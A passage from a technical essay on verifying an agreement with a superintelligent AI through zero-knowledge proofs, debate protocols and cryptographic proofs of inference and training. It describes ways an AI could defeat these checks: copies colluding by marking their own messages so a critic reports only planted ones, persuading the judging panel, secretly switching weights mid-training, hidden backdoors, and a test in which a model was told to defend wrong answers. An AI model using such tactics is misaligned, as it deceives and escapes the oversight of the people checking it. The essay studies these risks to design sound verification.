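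| Statistical secrecy, computational soundness | The AI's secret is safe; the AI might be able to forge a proof | The humans' secret is safe; they could forge a proof only by breaking the assumption |

Whether the AI or the humans are the prover, the computational assumption should be about the limits of humans, because both parties know much more about what humans can compute than about what a superintelligence can. When the AI is the prover, this means statistical soundness. The AI's secrets are then protected only by the limits of human computing, and humans could store its commitments and break them decades later with better computers or another AI's help, though the AI can judge that risk better than anyone.

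However, statistical soundness requires a lot of communication. If the prover uses Naor's method to commit to the colours of a graph with 500 points and 1,000 lines, at two bits per colour, it sends 48 kilobytes per round and about 1.3 gigabytes over 27,700 rounds. The succinct arguments that make zero knowledge practical are sound only if the AI cannot break a computational assumption, which is the wrong party to assume this about because it is much stronger than the verifier.

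### The identity and training clauses

The registered hash of the weights can serve as the commitment for the identity clause. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system in which an AI provider publishes such a commitment and then returns each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. The earlier formula relied on every server to report the hash of its weights honestly. A proof removes that reliance, but only for the answer it accompanies.

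The proof would show humans that the registered weights produced a given answer to a given question, and would reveal nothing else about the weights. But the answers are not secret, and someone with enough of them could train an imitation. A plain hash of the weights also lets anyone who obtains a stolen copy confirm that it is genuine. The registrar can prevent this by adding a secret random string to the weights file before hashing it.

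For the training clause, the AI commits to its log and proves that every run used at most 10^24 operations, without revealing the size of any run. For each run, it subtracts the number of operations from 10^24, writes the difference as 80 binary digits, and commits to each digit. It then proves in zero knowledge that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits represent the correct difference. A run over the limit gives a negative difference, which in arithmetic modulo a very large prime becomes a number far too large to write in 80 binary digits.

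Humans would learn that every run in the log was within the limit. The size, purpose, data and methods of the runs would stay hidden. The length of the proof might reveal the number of runs, so the AI should pad its log with blank entries up to a fixed length. Proving that a particular run produced a particular model is harder.

The claim being proved can also reveal information. Babbush and colleagues proved that they had a circuit of a certain size that performs one key step of the attack correctly on most inputs. They acknowledge that this wording reveals two features of their design, though neither would surprise an expert. About two months later, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits with similar costs. Gidney (2026), a member of Babbush's team, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that Schrottenloher had pieced together the main ideas from the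 team's earlier papers. Gidney adds that merely knowing a solution exists can help people find it, and he now thinks the team should have published the circuits. A proof that an AI had reached some new ability with very little computation could help rival developers in the same way, whereas a proof that it stayed under a limit would help them much less.

### What else the secrecy hides

The main objection to using zero-knowledge proofs in an agreement is that they also hide any problem the predicate does not cover. An inspector who reads a training log can notice suspicious things that nobody thought to mention in the treaty, such as an empty log or a long series of runs just under the limit. A zero-knowledge proof would pass in both cases, and the inspector would learn only that it had passed.

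Google's proof had a problem of this kind. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how the security company exploited flaws in the program that checked the secret circuit to produce a valid-looking proof of a false claim. Nobody could have distinguished this proof from a genuine one by examining it. If the circuit behind the false claim had been public, experts could have seen that its design broke the rules of quantum computing. Google has fixed the flaws, which did not affect its scientific claims.

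One remedy is to widen the predicate to close the known loopholes. The parties can also agree that the inspector may ask further questions later. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) discusses audits in which the provider computes any requested function of its hidden data and returns the result with a zero-knowledge proof. An inspector could ask how many runs used more than 90 percent of the permitted operations, and the AI would have to answer from the log it had already committed to. Each answer reveals a little more, so the parties would have to decide in advance which questions are allowed, and someone would still have to think of the right ones to ask.

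An AI inspector might not need a list of questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests letting an AI system examine sensitive data and release only a harmless conclusion. It warns that models capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy and would need better protection against inputs designed to manipulate them. If the inspected party is a superintelligence, it would choose much of what the inspector reads.

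The parties can also agree to temporary secrecy. In the scheme of Philippe and colleagues, a state commits to a complete declaration of its sites and assets, then reveals the contents in stages as inspections and diplomacy progress. They apply it to the possible denuclearisation of North Korea. An AI could do the same with its declared computing sites by sealing the details of each one separately. Suppose it declares 1,000 sites and lies about ten of them. If inspectors unseal the entries for 100 randomly chosen sites and visit them, they have a 65 percent chance of catching at least one lie. With 300 sites, the chance is 97 percent, and the details of the other 700 remain secret.

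If inspectors find a site that the AI left out, the AI can't claim to have declared it, because no sealed entry will open to that location. A list this short could use Naor's method, which would give even a superintelligence almost no chance of changing an entry later. But sealed entries protect nobody until someone opens them, so humans should inspect the sites that matter most before giving up anything they cannot take back.

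## Two provers, debate and terms that need human judgement

A verifier can check more by questioning two provers separately than by questioning one, because the provers, like suspects whom police interview separately, can't compare answers. Two provers that argue against each other can also help settle claims that depend on human judgement, such as the specimen agreement's clause that the AI does not manipulate people.

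### Provers in separate rooms

Suppose provers P and Q claim that they can colour the three points of a triangle with two colours so that the two ends of every line have different colours. This is impossible, but a single prover could hide it by answering "red and blue" whichever line the verifier asked about. With two provers, the verifier picks a line at random and asks P for the colours of both ends. It asks Q for the colour of one of those ends, also picked at random. The verifier rejects if P names the same colour twice or if Q disagrees with P.

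Q doesn't know which line the verifier picked, so its answers amount to a fixed colouring of the triangle. Any such colouring leaves at least one line with the same colour at both ends. When the verifier picks that line, P has to name two different colours, so it contradicts Q at one of the ends. The verifier therefore catches the lie with probability at least 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6, in each round. The provers' chance of surviving 100 rounds is at most about one in 80 million. Agreeing on a strategy beforehand doesn't improve their odds, as long as they cannot communicate once the questions start.

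In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that separated provers can establish every claim in NEXP, the class of problems whose certificates may be exponentially long (the theorem MIP = NEXP). For example, they can establish that a graph with 2^100 points, described by a short program, has a valid three-colouring. Nobody could write the colouring down, and if only one line joined two points of the same colour, a random question would almost never find it. The provers therefore encode the colouring as a polynomial, which spreads errors as in the PCP theorem. NEXP also includes claims about perfect play in chess on arbitrarily large boards, which a single prover probably cannot establish.

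Provers that share entangled quantum particles can coordinate their answers without sending messages. In a standard test, separated players who share only notes win at most 75 percent of the rounds, while players with entangled particles win about 85 percent. This coordination can break a protocol designed for provers without entanglement, though Tsuyoshi Ito and Thomas Vidick showed in 2012 that every problem in NEXP has a protocol that withstands it. Honest provers can also use entanglement. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and four colleagues proved that entangled provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier that a program eventually stops, however long it runs (MIP* = RE). This result would be of little use for an agreement, because no physical prover could carry out the protocol in general. The parties would also usually want to prove the opposite kind of claim, such as that a program never breaks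 a rule, and such claims are outside RE.

Two copies of one AI could count as separate provers. The guarantee allows for provers that share a plan, so it still holds if they also share weights and goals. The copies only have to be unable to communicate during the questioning, and the speed of light can ensure that. Light takes 10 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres. If the verifier runs two stations that far apart, asks one question from each at the same moment, and accepts only answers that arrive in less than 10 milliseconds, neither answer can depend on the other question, wherever the AI keeps its hardware. In 2021 physicists ran a three-colouring protocol this way with provers as little as 60 metres apart. Honest copies need to have their answers ready in advance, and the verifier has to keep its questions secret until it asks them.

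### How a debate reaches PSPACE

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different use of two provers in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AIs defend opposite answers in front of a judge who is weaker than either of them. Suppose Alice claims that a program will accept its input after 2^60 steps, and Bob denies it:

1. Alice states what the program's memory contains at the halfway point.
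2. Bob says which half of the run contains an error.
3. They repeat this with the half that Bob chose.
4. After 60 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

If Alice is lying, at least one half of her account is wrong in every round, and Bob wins if he can find it. If she is telling the truth, both halves are always right, and she wins whatever Bob does. A program with polynomial memory can take at most exponentially many steps before it repeats a state, so a polynomial number of rounds is enough. Debate therefore covers all of PSPACE, as interactive proofs with one prover do, but the judge doesn't need coin tosses or polynomials.

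### Claims that depend on an oracle

An *oracle* is a source of answers, such as a human judge, a database or a sensor, whose inner workings the proof system cannot use. A result *relativizes* if it stays true no matter which oracle the computation can consult. As Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*, IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Its proof relies on sum-check, which needs a complete formula and so cannot handle steps that consult a human judge.

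The debate result does relativize, because the halving argument doesn't depend on what happens inside a step. If the last remaining step is "ask the panel whether message 417,203 is manipulative", the judge asks the panel that one question. This is why the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, in a statement that Chen and colleagues quote, says an interactive proof must relativize to matter to AI safety.

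Suppose an AI claims that a human panel would object to none of its million messages, when in fact the panel would object to exactly one. A verifier who reads 1,000 messages at random has a 0.1 percent chance of finding that message. A rival AI that knows which message it is can point it out to the verifier.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The 2018 result assumes that Bob can always tell which half is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how this assumption can fail. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, Alice can build an argument whose flaw is much harder to find than the argument was to write.

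For example, Alice might claim that a 600-digit number has no divisor between 2 and its square root. Bob knows this is false, because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Alice splits the range in two and claims that neither half contains a divisor. To choose the right half to challenge, Bob would have to know roughly where a divisor is, and for a number this size that can be impractically hard. If he guesses, he has to guess right about 1,000 times in a row, so he will almost certainly end up challenging a true statement. Alice may not know where a divisor is either. In this example the judge could also run the primality test, but most questions have no such test.

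Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave a partial solution in 2024 with *doubly efficient debate*, which covers tasks that an honest debater can carry out step by step in polynomial time. Alice writes out the whole computation, including the answer she expects from the human at each point, and Bob can find any error because he can do the same computation. The human answers only a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is. But the debaters still have to work through the whole computation. If each claim in an argument splits into 99 sub-claims, there are about 9 × 10^19 claims ten levels down, which is too many even for a very fast AI.

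In 2025 the same three researchers proposed *prover–estimator debate*, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, Bob estimates the probability that each one is true, and Alice must pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden an error she cannot locate herself, she doesn't know which estimate to dispute. The method requires a *stable* argument, in which small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the method's guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and that Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

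### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) calculates how many bits of a debate the judge needs to see. It treats the computation as a circuit. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit with s gates, Bob's answer is log2(s) bits long. The judge reads it and then looks up three of Alice's values, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, the judge therefore reads about 23 bits.

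Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debates can settle every problem in PSPACE with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. If the answer depends on every input bit, the judge must read at least log2(n) bits. For a million-bit input, that minimum is about 20 bits, and their method needs about 63 if checking the original debate takes a circuit of n^3 gates. Their result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help with the obfuscated arguments problem.

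### Ruling out fragile arguments

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 covers the same stable arguments as prover–estimator debate, but with a stronger guarantee. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because he picks one of the 66 at random. His chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 17 in 66, or about 26 percent. Alice then has to defend that sub-claim by splitting it in turn, and at the lowest level a human judges the single statement left.

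If Alice had said that only 50 papers support her, one mistake could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob win immediately by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to error.

The same idea works for other ways of combining sub-claims. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form such a set, so when Bob uses these smallest weights and picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 papers, ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the conclusion required all 99 sub-claims to be true, ρ would be 99.

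With d levels, each run of the debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Three levels of 99 sub-claims produce 970,299 statements at the bottom, but about 800 runs, each ending in one human judgement, reduce the chance that a lie survives to one in a million. An honest Alice wins every run if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and find an argument with a low ρ. On every individual question, each debater does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does.

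Li and colleagues also prove that, for a given argument, no protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle can work with substantially fewer than ρ^d questions. This is consistent with the logarithmic bound, which covers only what the judge reads and assumes that Bob already knows where the flaw is, because Li and colleagues also count the questions Bob has to ask to find it.

In all these results the human's answers are correct by definition. If real judges made random mistakes in 1 percent of cases, an honest Alice would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of winning all 800 runs. The parties would have to tolerate some losses and use many more runs to tell an honest debater from a dishonest one.

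### One prover and an oracle

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable AIs, at least one of which has an incentive to tell the truth. They therefore ask when a single prover is enough. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover system works for every computation that consults an oracle. For example, suppose an AI claims that its log contains an even number of manipulative messages. One wrong answer would change the result, so the verifier itself has to ask the panel about every message.

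A single prover is enough if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If the prover reports a false result, more than that fraction of the answers in its record must be wrong, and the verifier can find one by checking a random sample. If ε is 1 percent, 1,000 random checks would miss all the wrong answers less than once in 23,000 attempts.

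The verifier must also check that the record contains the right questions, because later questions may depend on earlier answers. The prover therefore first sends checksums of the record. It then proves, stage by stage, that each question the verifier samples follows from the answers before it. One version of this protocol is statistically sound.

A single prover is also enough if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs just one query, but the protocol is only computationally sound. Any fixed database can be extended to such a polynomial, so this method works for a computation that looks things up in an agreed register, but not for one that consults a human panel, because a panel can judge only messages that exist.

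### Experiments with debaters and judges

Early experiments gave the debaters an advantage by letting them read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues tested human debaters. Human judges answered 84 percent of the questions correctly with debate, and 74 percent when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the debate, and AI judges were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent.

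Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in 2024, including some where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. According to Hammond and Adam-Day's summary, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, but only slightly more accurate than when they answered alone. Debate may have added little to the judge's own accuracy because nobody had trained the models to debate. Later that year, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained models and found that training made judges more accurate when they judged debates, but not when they heard from a single adviser.

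Hammond and Adam-Day trained the verifier as well. They collected human-written solutions to programming problems and had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, insert a subtle bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o-mini then had to identify the faulty programs by questioning the larger GPT-4o. After eight rounds of training, it was around 11 percent more accurate than a verifier trained alone, whether it questioned one prover or two cooperating ones. With two provers, it also had the fewest programs that it misjudged on every one of its ten attempts. Debate improved accuracy less. A better training method also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so the training method matters as well as the questioning. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that such training partly teaches the prover to mislead, and that their results do not guarantee safety.

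Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, used models without special training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and breaks its reasoning into three to five sub-claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest sub-claim. An answer counts as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changes it. On 198 graduate-level science questions, with GPT-5.4 as the prover and GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier, 97.6 percent of the reliable answers were correct, compared with 62.8 percent of the others.

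The method failed when the questions were too hard for the verifier. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 513 expert-level problems from Humanity's Last Exam. Only 15 percent of the answers Haiku approved were correct, compared with 22 percent of the rest. The difference could be due to chance, but Haiku's approval clearly didn't help identify correct answers. Sedoc and colleagues suspect that Haiku challenged what it partly understood and accepted what it couldn't evaluate. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much better on the same problems, with 59 percent of approved answers correct, compared with 31 percent of the rest. Humans checking a superintelligence would be closer to Haiku's position than to that of the stronger pair.

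Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) also tested a dishonest prover in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They told Sonnet the right answer to each science question and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Sonnet fooled the verifier, Haiku, in 12 of 198 cases. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked for a convincing defence, it succeeded in 18, though this increase could be chance. They tried only two simple instructions, so the results don't set an upper limit on how often a determined prover could succeed.

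Zhang and colleagues also work out what happens when a human verifier makes mistakes. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the human carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the human does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The example is a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. The human checks one requirement at random each time, so q is 0.99. If c is 0.9, the human needs more than 300 passed checks to reduce the chance of accepting a faulty schedule to 5 percent. But a correct schedule also has to pass all those checks, and it almost certainly wouldn't if each of the human's mistakes led to a rejection. More checks therefore help only if each one is very easy to do correctly. No people took part in these tests, so the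 values of c are assumptions.

### The influence clause

To apply these methods to the influence clause, the parties could keep a complete log of the AI's messages and have a human panel, acting as the oracle, say whether each one is manipulative. If the AI claims that the panel would object to none of a million messages, a single wrong answer overturns the claim. In Li and colleagues' terms, ρ is a million, and the claim is not robust enough for a single prover. The panel would have to read almost every message unless a critic already knows which ones to check.

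A clause that tolerates some violations is much easier to check. Suppose the clause allows up to 1 percent of a million messages to be manipulative, and the AI admits to 0.1 percent. If the AI has exceeded the limit, it must be hiding at least 9,001 manipulative messages, and the panel would almost certainly find one by reading about 1,500 messages at random. This check needs no critic, but the clause allows 10,000 manipulative messages, and a superintelligence may need only one if it goes to the right person. The parties could reduce that risk by having the panel read every message to heads of government and others with unusual power.

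Under the strict clause, the critic would have to be about as capable as the AI, and the only candidate may be a copy of it. Debaters can communicate, but their goals have to conflict. A copy whose goal is to get humans to accept a false report will raise no objection, and the panel will see the same thing as if the log were clean. Separated provers can be copies, because their guarantee holds even if they share a goal, but they can't replace the critic, because MIP = NEXP relies on polynomials and does not relativize either.

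The parties could reward the critic for every violation it finds, but the reward would have to be worth more to it than whatever the copies could gain from a successful breach. They could also test the critic by planting manipulative messages in the log. But the AI could mark its own messages in a way that its copy recognises, and the copy could then report only the planted ones. A critic from another developer would make this kind of collusion harder. Sedoc and colleagues say collusion would defeat their method, and none of these experiments tested it.

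Even with an honest critic, the guarantee depends on the panel's judgement, because the theorems assume the panel's answers are correct. If the AI can persuade the panel that anything is harmless, its claim that the panel would object to nothing is true, and the debate will confirm it. The parties can at least keep the debaters' rhetoric away from the panel, because the critic needs only 20 bits to identify one message in a million.

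The panel does have to read the message, which comes from the system whose persuasiveness is the problem. It also needs to know who received the message, because a true sentence may manipulate one reader and inform another. A campaign could consist of thousands of individually harmless messages, so the panel would sometimes have to judge a whole series. Reasonable people would disagree about many of these cases, and Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements from their guarantees. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. This corrects occasional mistakes, but it doesn't help if a message persuades nearly everyone.

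## Certifying what an AI computed and how it was trained

The specimen agreement's identity clause concerns which model produced an answer, and its training clause concerns how many operations went into making a model. Both are about computations, so checking them requires no panel of judges. Cryptographers can now certify single answers from models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Certifying the training of such a model would still take far too much computing power, but the parties can check training with less computation if they can trust some hardware or a second worker.

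### Turning a neural network into equations

*Inference* means running a trained model. The prompt goes in as numbers, passes through dozens of layers of arithmetic, and comes out as a prediction of the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A proof of inference establishes that a particular model, given a particular prompt, produces a particular reply. Most systems work roughly like this:

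1. The provider commits to the model's weights and publishes the commitment. It does this once per model.
2. It replaces the model's decimal numbers with whole numbers, because proof systems use exact arithmetic modulo a prime.
3. It runs the model and records every intermediate value.
4. Starting from the reply, it proves that each layer's output follows from that layer's weights and input. The input is the previous layer's output, so the chain ends at the prompt, which the verifier can read.
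5. It opens the commitment to the weights at the few random points that these checks require.

Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying large matrices. Each entry of the product is a sum, so sum-check can reduce a claim about the whole product to one claim about the weights and one about the input. Other operations, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as polynomials, so the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs.

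Working modulo a prime can hide errors, because numbers that differ by a multiple of the prime look the same. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system whose prime is about 2.1 billion. A single sum inside a large model can reach half a billion, so Sable limits the size of the numbers in every equation to keep them below the prime.

The table method has a less obvious weakness. It counts how often each value occurs, but these counts are also modulo the prime, so a wrong value that occurs exactly 2,130,706,433 times has a count of zero. Running a model with 32 billion parameters on 16,384 tokens takes about 700 billion lookups, enough for a wrong value to occur that many times. Sable prevents this by splitting the lookups into groups smaller than the prime.

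### Proofs of inference from 2024 to 2026

Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM in 2024. It took close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, which handles a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Sable appeared in the same month.

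| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use for each token | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17 s on 24 processor threads |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s on one processor core |

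*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) is the source for the zkLLM figures, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) is the source for FlashProve's. The hardware differs, so the times are only roughly comparable. Comparing FlashProve with VerInf, an earlier system that ran on the same Llama model, gives a better measure of progress. VerInf took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

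Proving still takes much more computing time than running the model. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as ordinary serving, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software. Even so, Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents.

The two newer systems also prove different things. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the model's top choice after the given text, though it can check every token of a reply by a looser standard. It doesn't check random choices, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes the check. Sable checks every token, as well as the random choices and the rule for when to stop. However, FlashProve hides the model's weights, while Sable's proofs would gradually leak them, and about 20,000 would be enough to reveal a secret model.

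Both systems rely on hash functions, which makes them safer against a superintelligent prover than zkLLM, whose commitments rely on elliptic curves. However, Sable's soundness error is about 2^-103, far above the maximum of 2^-128 that a fifty-year agreement should require.

People who can accept a weaker guarantee can use checks that take much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol in which the provider commits to all intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along a path through the network. This check will probably detect a swap of the whole model, but will probably miss changes to a few values elsewhere in the network.

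### The rounding problem

A proof usually covers a slightly different model from the one people use. Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Graphics chips add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same model can give slightly different results on different machines. Proof systems avoid this by using a version of the model that contains only whole numbers.

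The two versions often pick different tokens. Sable's whole-number model picks the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text collection. For FlashProve, Solberg cites a disagreement rate of 6.8 percent in one set of text and 9.4 percent in another. If disagreements were independent, a 6.8 percent rate would give a 100-token reply less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching at every position. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An honest provider that serves the ordinary model would therefore fail the strict check nearly every time.

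For the identity clause, the simplest solution is to register the whole-number version and require the AI to use it in service. This reduces accuracy only slightly. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a check that leaves the served model unchanged. The provider records its ordinary computation, and a program later proves that randomly chosen parts of the record are correct within the expected rounding error. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers who save money by using a cheaper model. An AI that changed only one important sentence would pass. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 10 percent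 requires 6.6 times as much proving work, and 10 percent of the tokens is still more than enough to change a sentence.

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) deal with rounding more directly in a theoretical paper, *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*. They extend the doubly efficient proof for circuits to a prover and verifier who both round their numbers. An honest prover always passes if its answer is within a small distance of the exact result. Any prover whose answer is off by more than a second, larger distance will almost certainly fail, however powerful it is. A dishonest prover could otherwise shrink its error a little in every round until it looked like rounding. Das and colleagues prevent this by working backwards from the last check to decide how much error to allow in each earlier one. The number of digits they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers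 in the circuit.

### Proving a training run

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the model processes a batch of data, a backward pass computes how each weight should change to reduce the errors, and an update applies those changes. A proof has to cover all three parts of every step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training often involves random choices, which the proof must also account for.

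In 2023 Sanjam Garg and colleagues did this for logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with about a thousand parameters. Kaizen, which Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, was a large advance because it handles neural networks. For each training step, it proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and a committed batch of data. It then combines that proof with the proof of all earlier steps, so the final certificate is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training runs.

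Producing the proof is slow. Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove each training step of its main example, VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, according to a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

Later systems can prove that steps in fine-tuning a language model were computed correctly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. These steps use low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

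Suppose the same factor of a thousand applied to a full training run of 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100, 100,000 chips would finish the training in 29 days. Producing the proof would take the same chips 79 years. At $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $140 million and the proof about $140 billion. A run at the agreement's limit of 10^24 operations would take 7 hours on the same chips, and its proof would take 289 days.

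This estimate is rough because full training updates every weight, which could make the factor higher or lower. The factor could also fall quickly, as it has for inference. At 50 times the cost of training, the proof for a run at the limit would take two weeks and cost $70 million, which governments could easily afford for something this important.

Proving only a random sample of training steps would cost less than proving them all. The AI would commit to the weights after every step, and the verifier would then pick the steps to prove. This works against an AI that falsifies many steps, but one that has secretly trained a different model needs to falsify only one. It records honest steps up to some point, replaces the weights with those of the secret model, and continues honestly from there. If the run has a million steps and the verifier samples 1,000, the verifier has a 99.9 percent chance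 of missing the switch.

### Cheaper ways to check training

A switch like this should at least cause an unusually large change in the weights. Hengrui Jia and colleagues used this idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in each interval. The verifier re-runs the intervals with the largest changes and accepts if the resulting weights are close to the recorded ones. It can't require an exact match because of rounding.

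Attackers soon exploited this tolerance. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues faked records by slightly altering data so that it appeared to lead from one chosen set of weights to the next. In 2023 Congyu Fang and colleagues found attacks that needed less computation and worked across many settings. In one, every recorded change is smaller than the tolerance, so the verifier accepts any explanation of that change. They concluded that building a provably secure version requires a much better understanding of how deep learning works.

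Proof-of-learning would not fit the training clause even if it were secure, because the clause needs evidence that the AI did *at most* a certain amount of work. Jia and colleagues wanted a model's owner to be able to show that they had trained it, so a record is evidence that someone did *at least* a certain amount.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud check the data instead. A model does slightly better than expected on examples it has just seen, so the verifier can test whether each saved version of the model does unusually well on the data that the trainer says it used just before saving it. The trainer also has to fix its random choices in advance. These tests caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. But they rely on a statistical pattern that a superintelligence that knew the tests might be able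 to produce without using the data. The tests could also miss a few added examples.

A verifier that could reproduce training exactly would need no tolerance. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh achieved this across different types of graphics chip in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The trainer computes with extra digits and then rounds, which removes most of the differences between chips. Two chips could still round a value differently if it lies very close to a rounding boundary. For example, one chip might get 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, which round to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the verifier rounds them the same way. The paper demonstrates the method on models with up to 117 million parameters.

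With exact reproduction, a *referee* with very little computing power can settle a dispute between two workers. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described this idea, *refereed delegation*, in 2011. For a training run, it works as follows:

1. Both workers run the same training program on the same data and record a hash of the weights after every step.
2. If their final hashes agree, the referee accepts the result.
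3. If not, the referee finds the first step on which they disagree by repeatedly halving the range, as in a debate. For a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons.
4. Both workers agree on the weights before that step, so the referee runs that one step and sees who is wrong.

In 2025 a system named Verde applied this method to neural networks. It adds the computation of one more training run, compared with a thousand for a full proof. For a run at the agreement's limit, the added computation costs about $1.4 million.

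Refereed delegation works only if at least one worker is honest. Song objects that this doesn't suit a company with secret weights, because no independent worker has a copy. For an agreement with a superintelligence, an honest worker is easier to find than an honest critic in a debate. A critic has to be about as capable as the AI, but a worker only has to run a fixed program, which an ordinary data centre under human control can do.

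*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests using a data centre that all parties have inspected and that can run computations on secret data without revealing it. The parties could re-run declared training there. The data centre would need about as much computing power as the AI used, and it would have to hold the AI's weights and data. The parties could delete these copies afterwards, but the AI would have to trust them to do so.

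### What an accepted certificate leaves open

A valid certificate shows that a specific computation on committed inputs gives a specific result. As Song says of his own system, it shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which machine produced it. It also doesn't show that no other computation took place, or that the data match their description.

This matters for the identity clause because the registered model may not have composed the reply it produced. Suppose a second, unregistered model writes a message, and a hidden instruction makes the registered model repeat it word for word. The proof is still valid, since the registered model did produce the reply. To prevent this, the parties have to include the complete prompt in the claim and let the verifier read it. They would also need to prove how any tools and stored memories produced their part of the prompt.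 Even then, the weights can contain a backdoor that no known test would detect.

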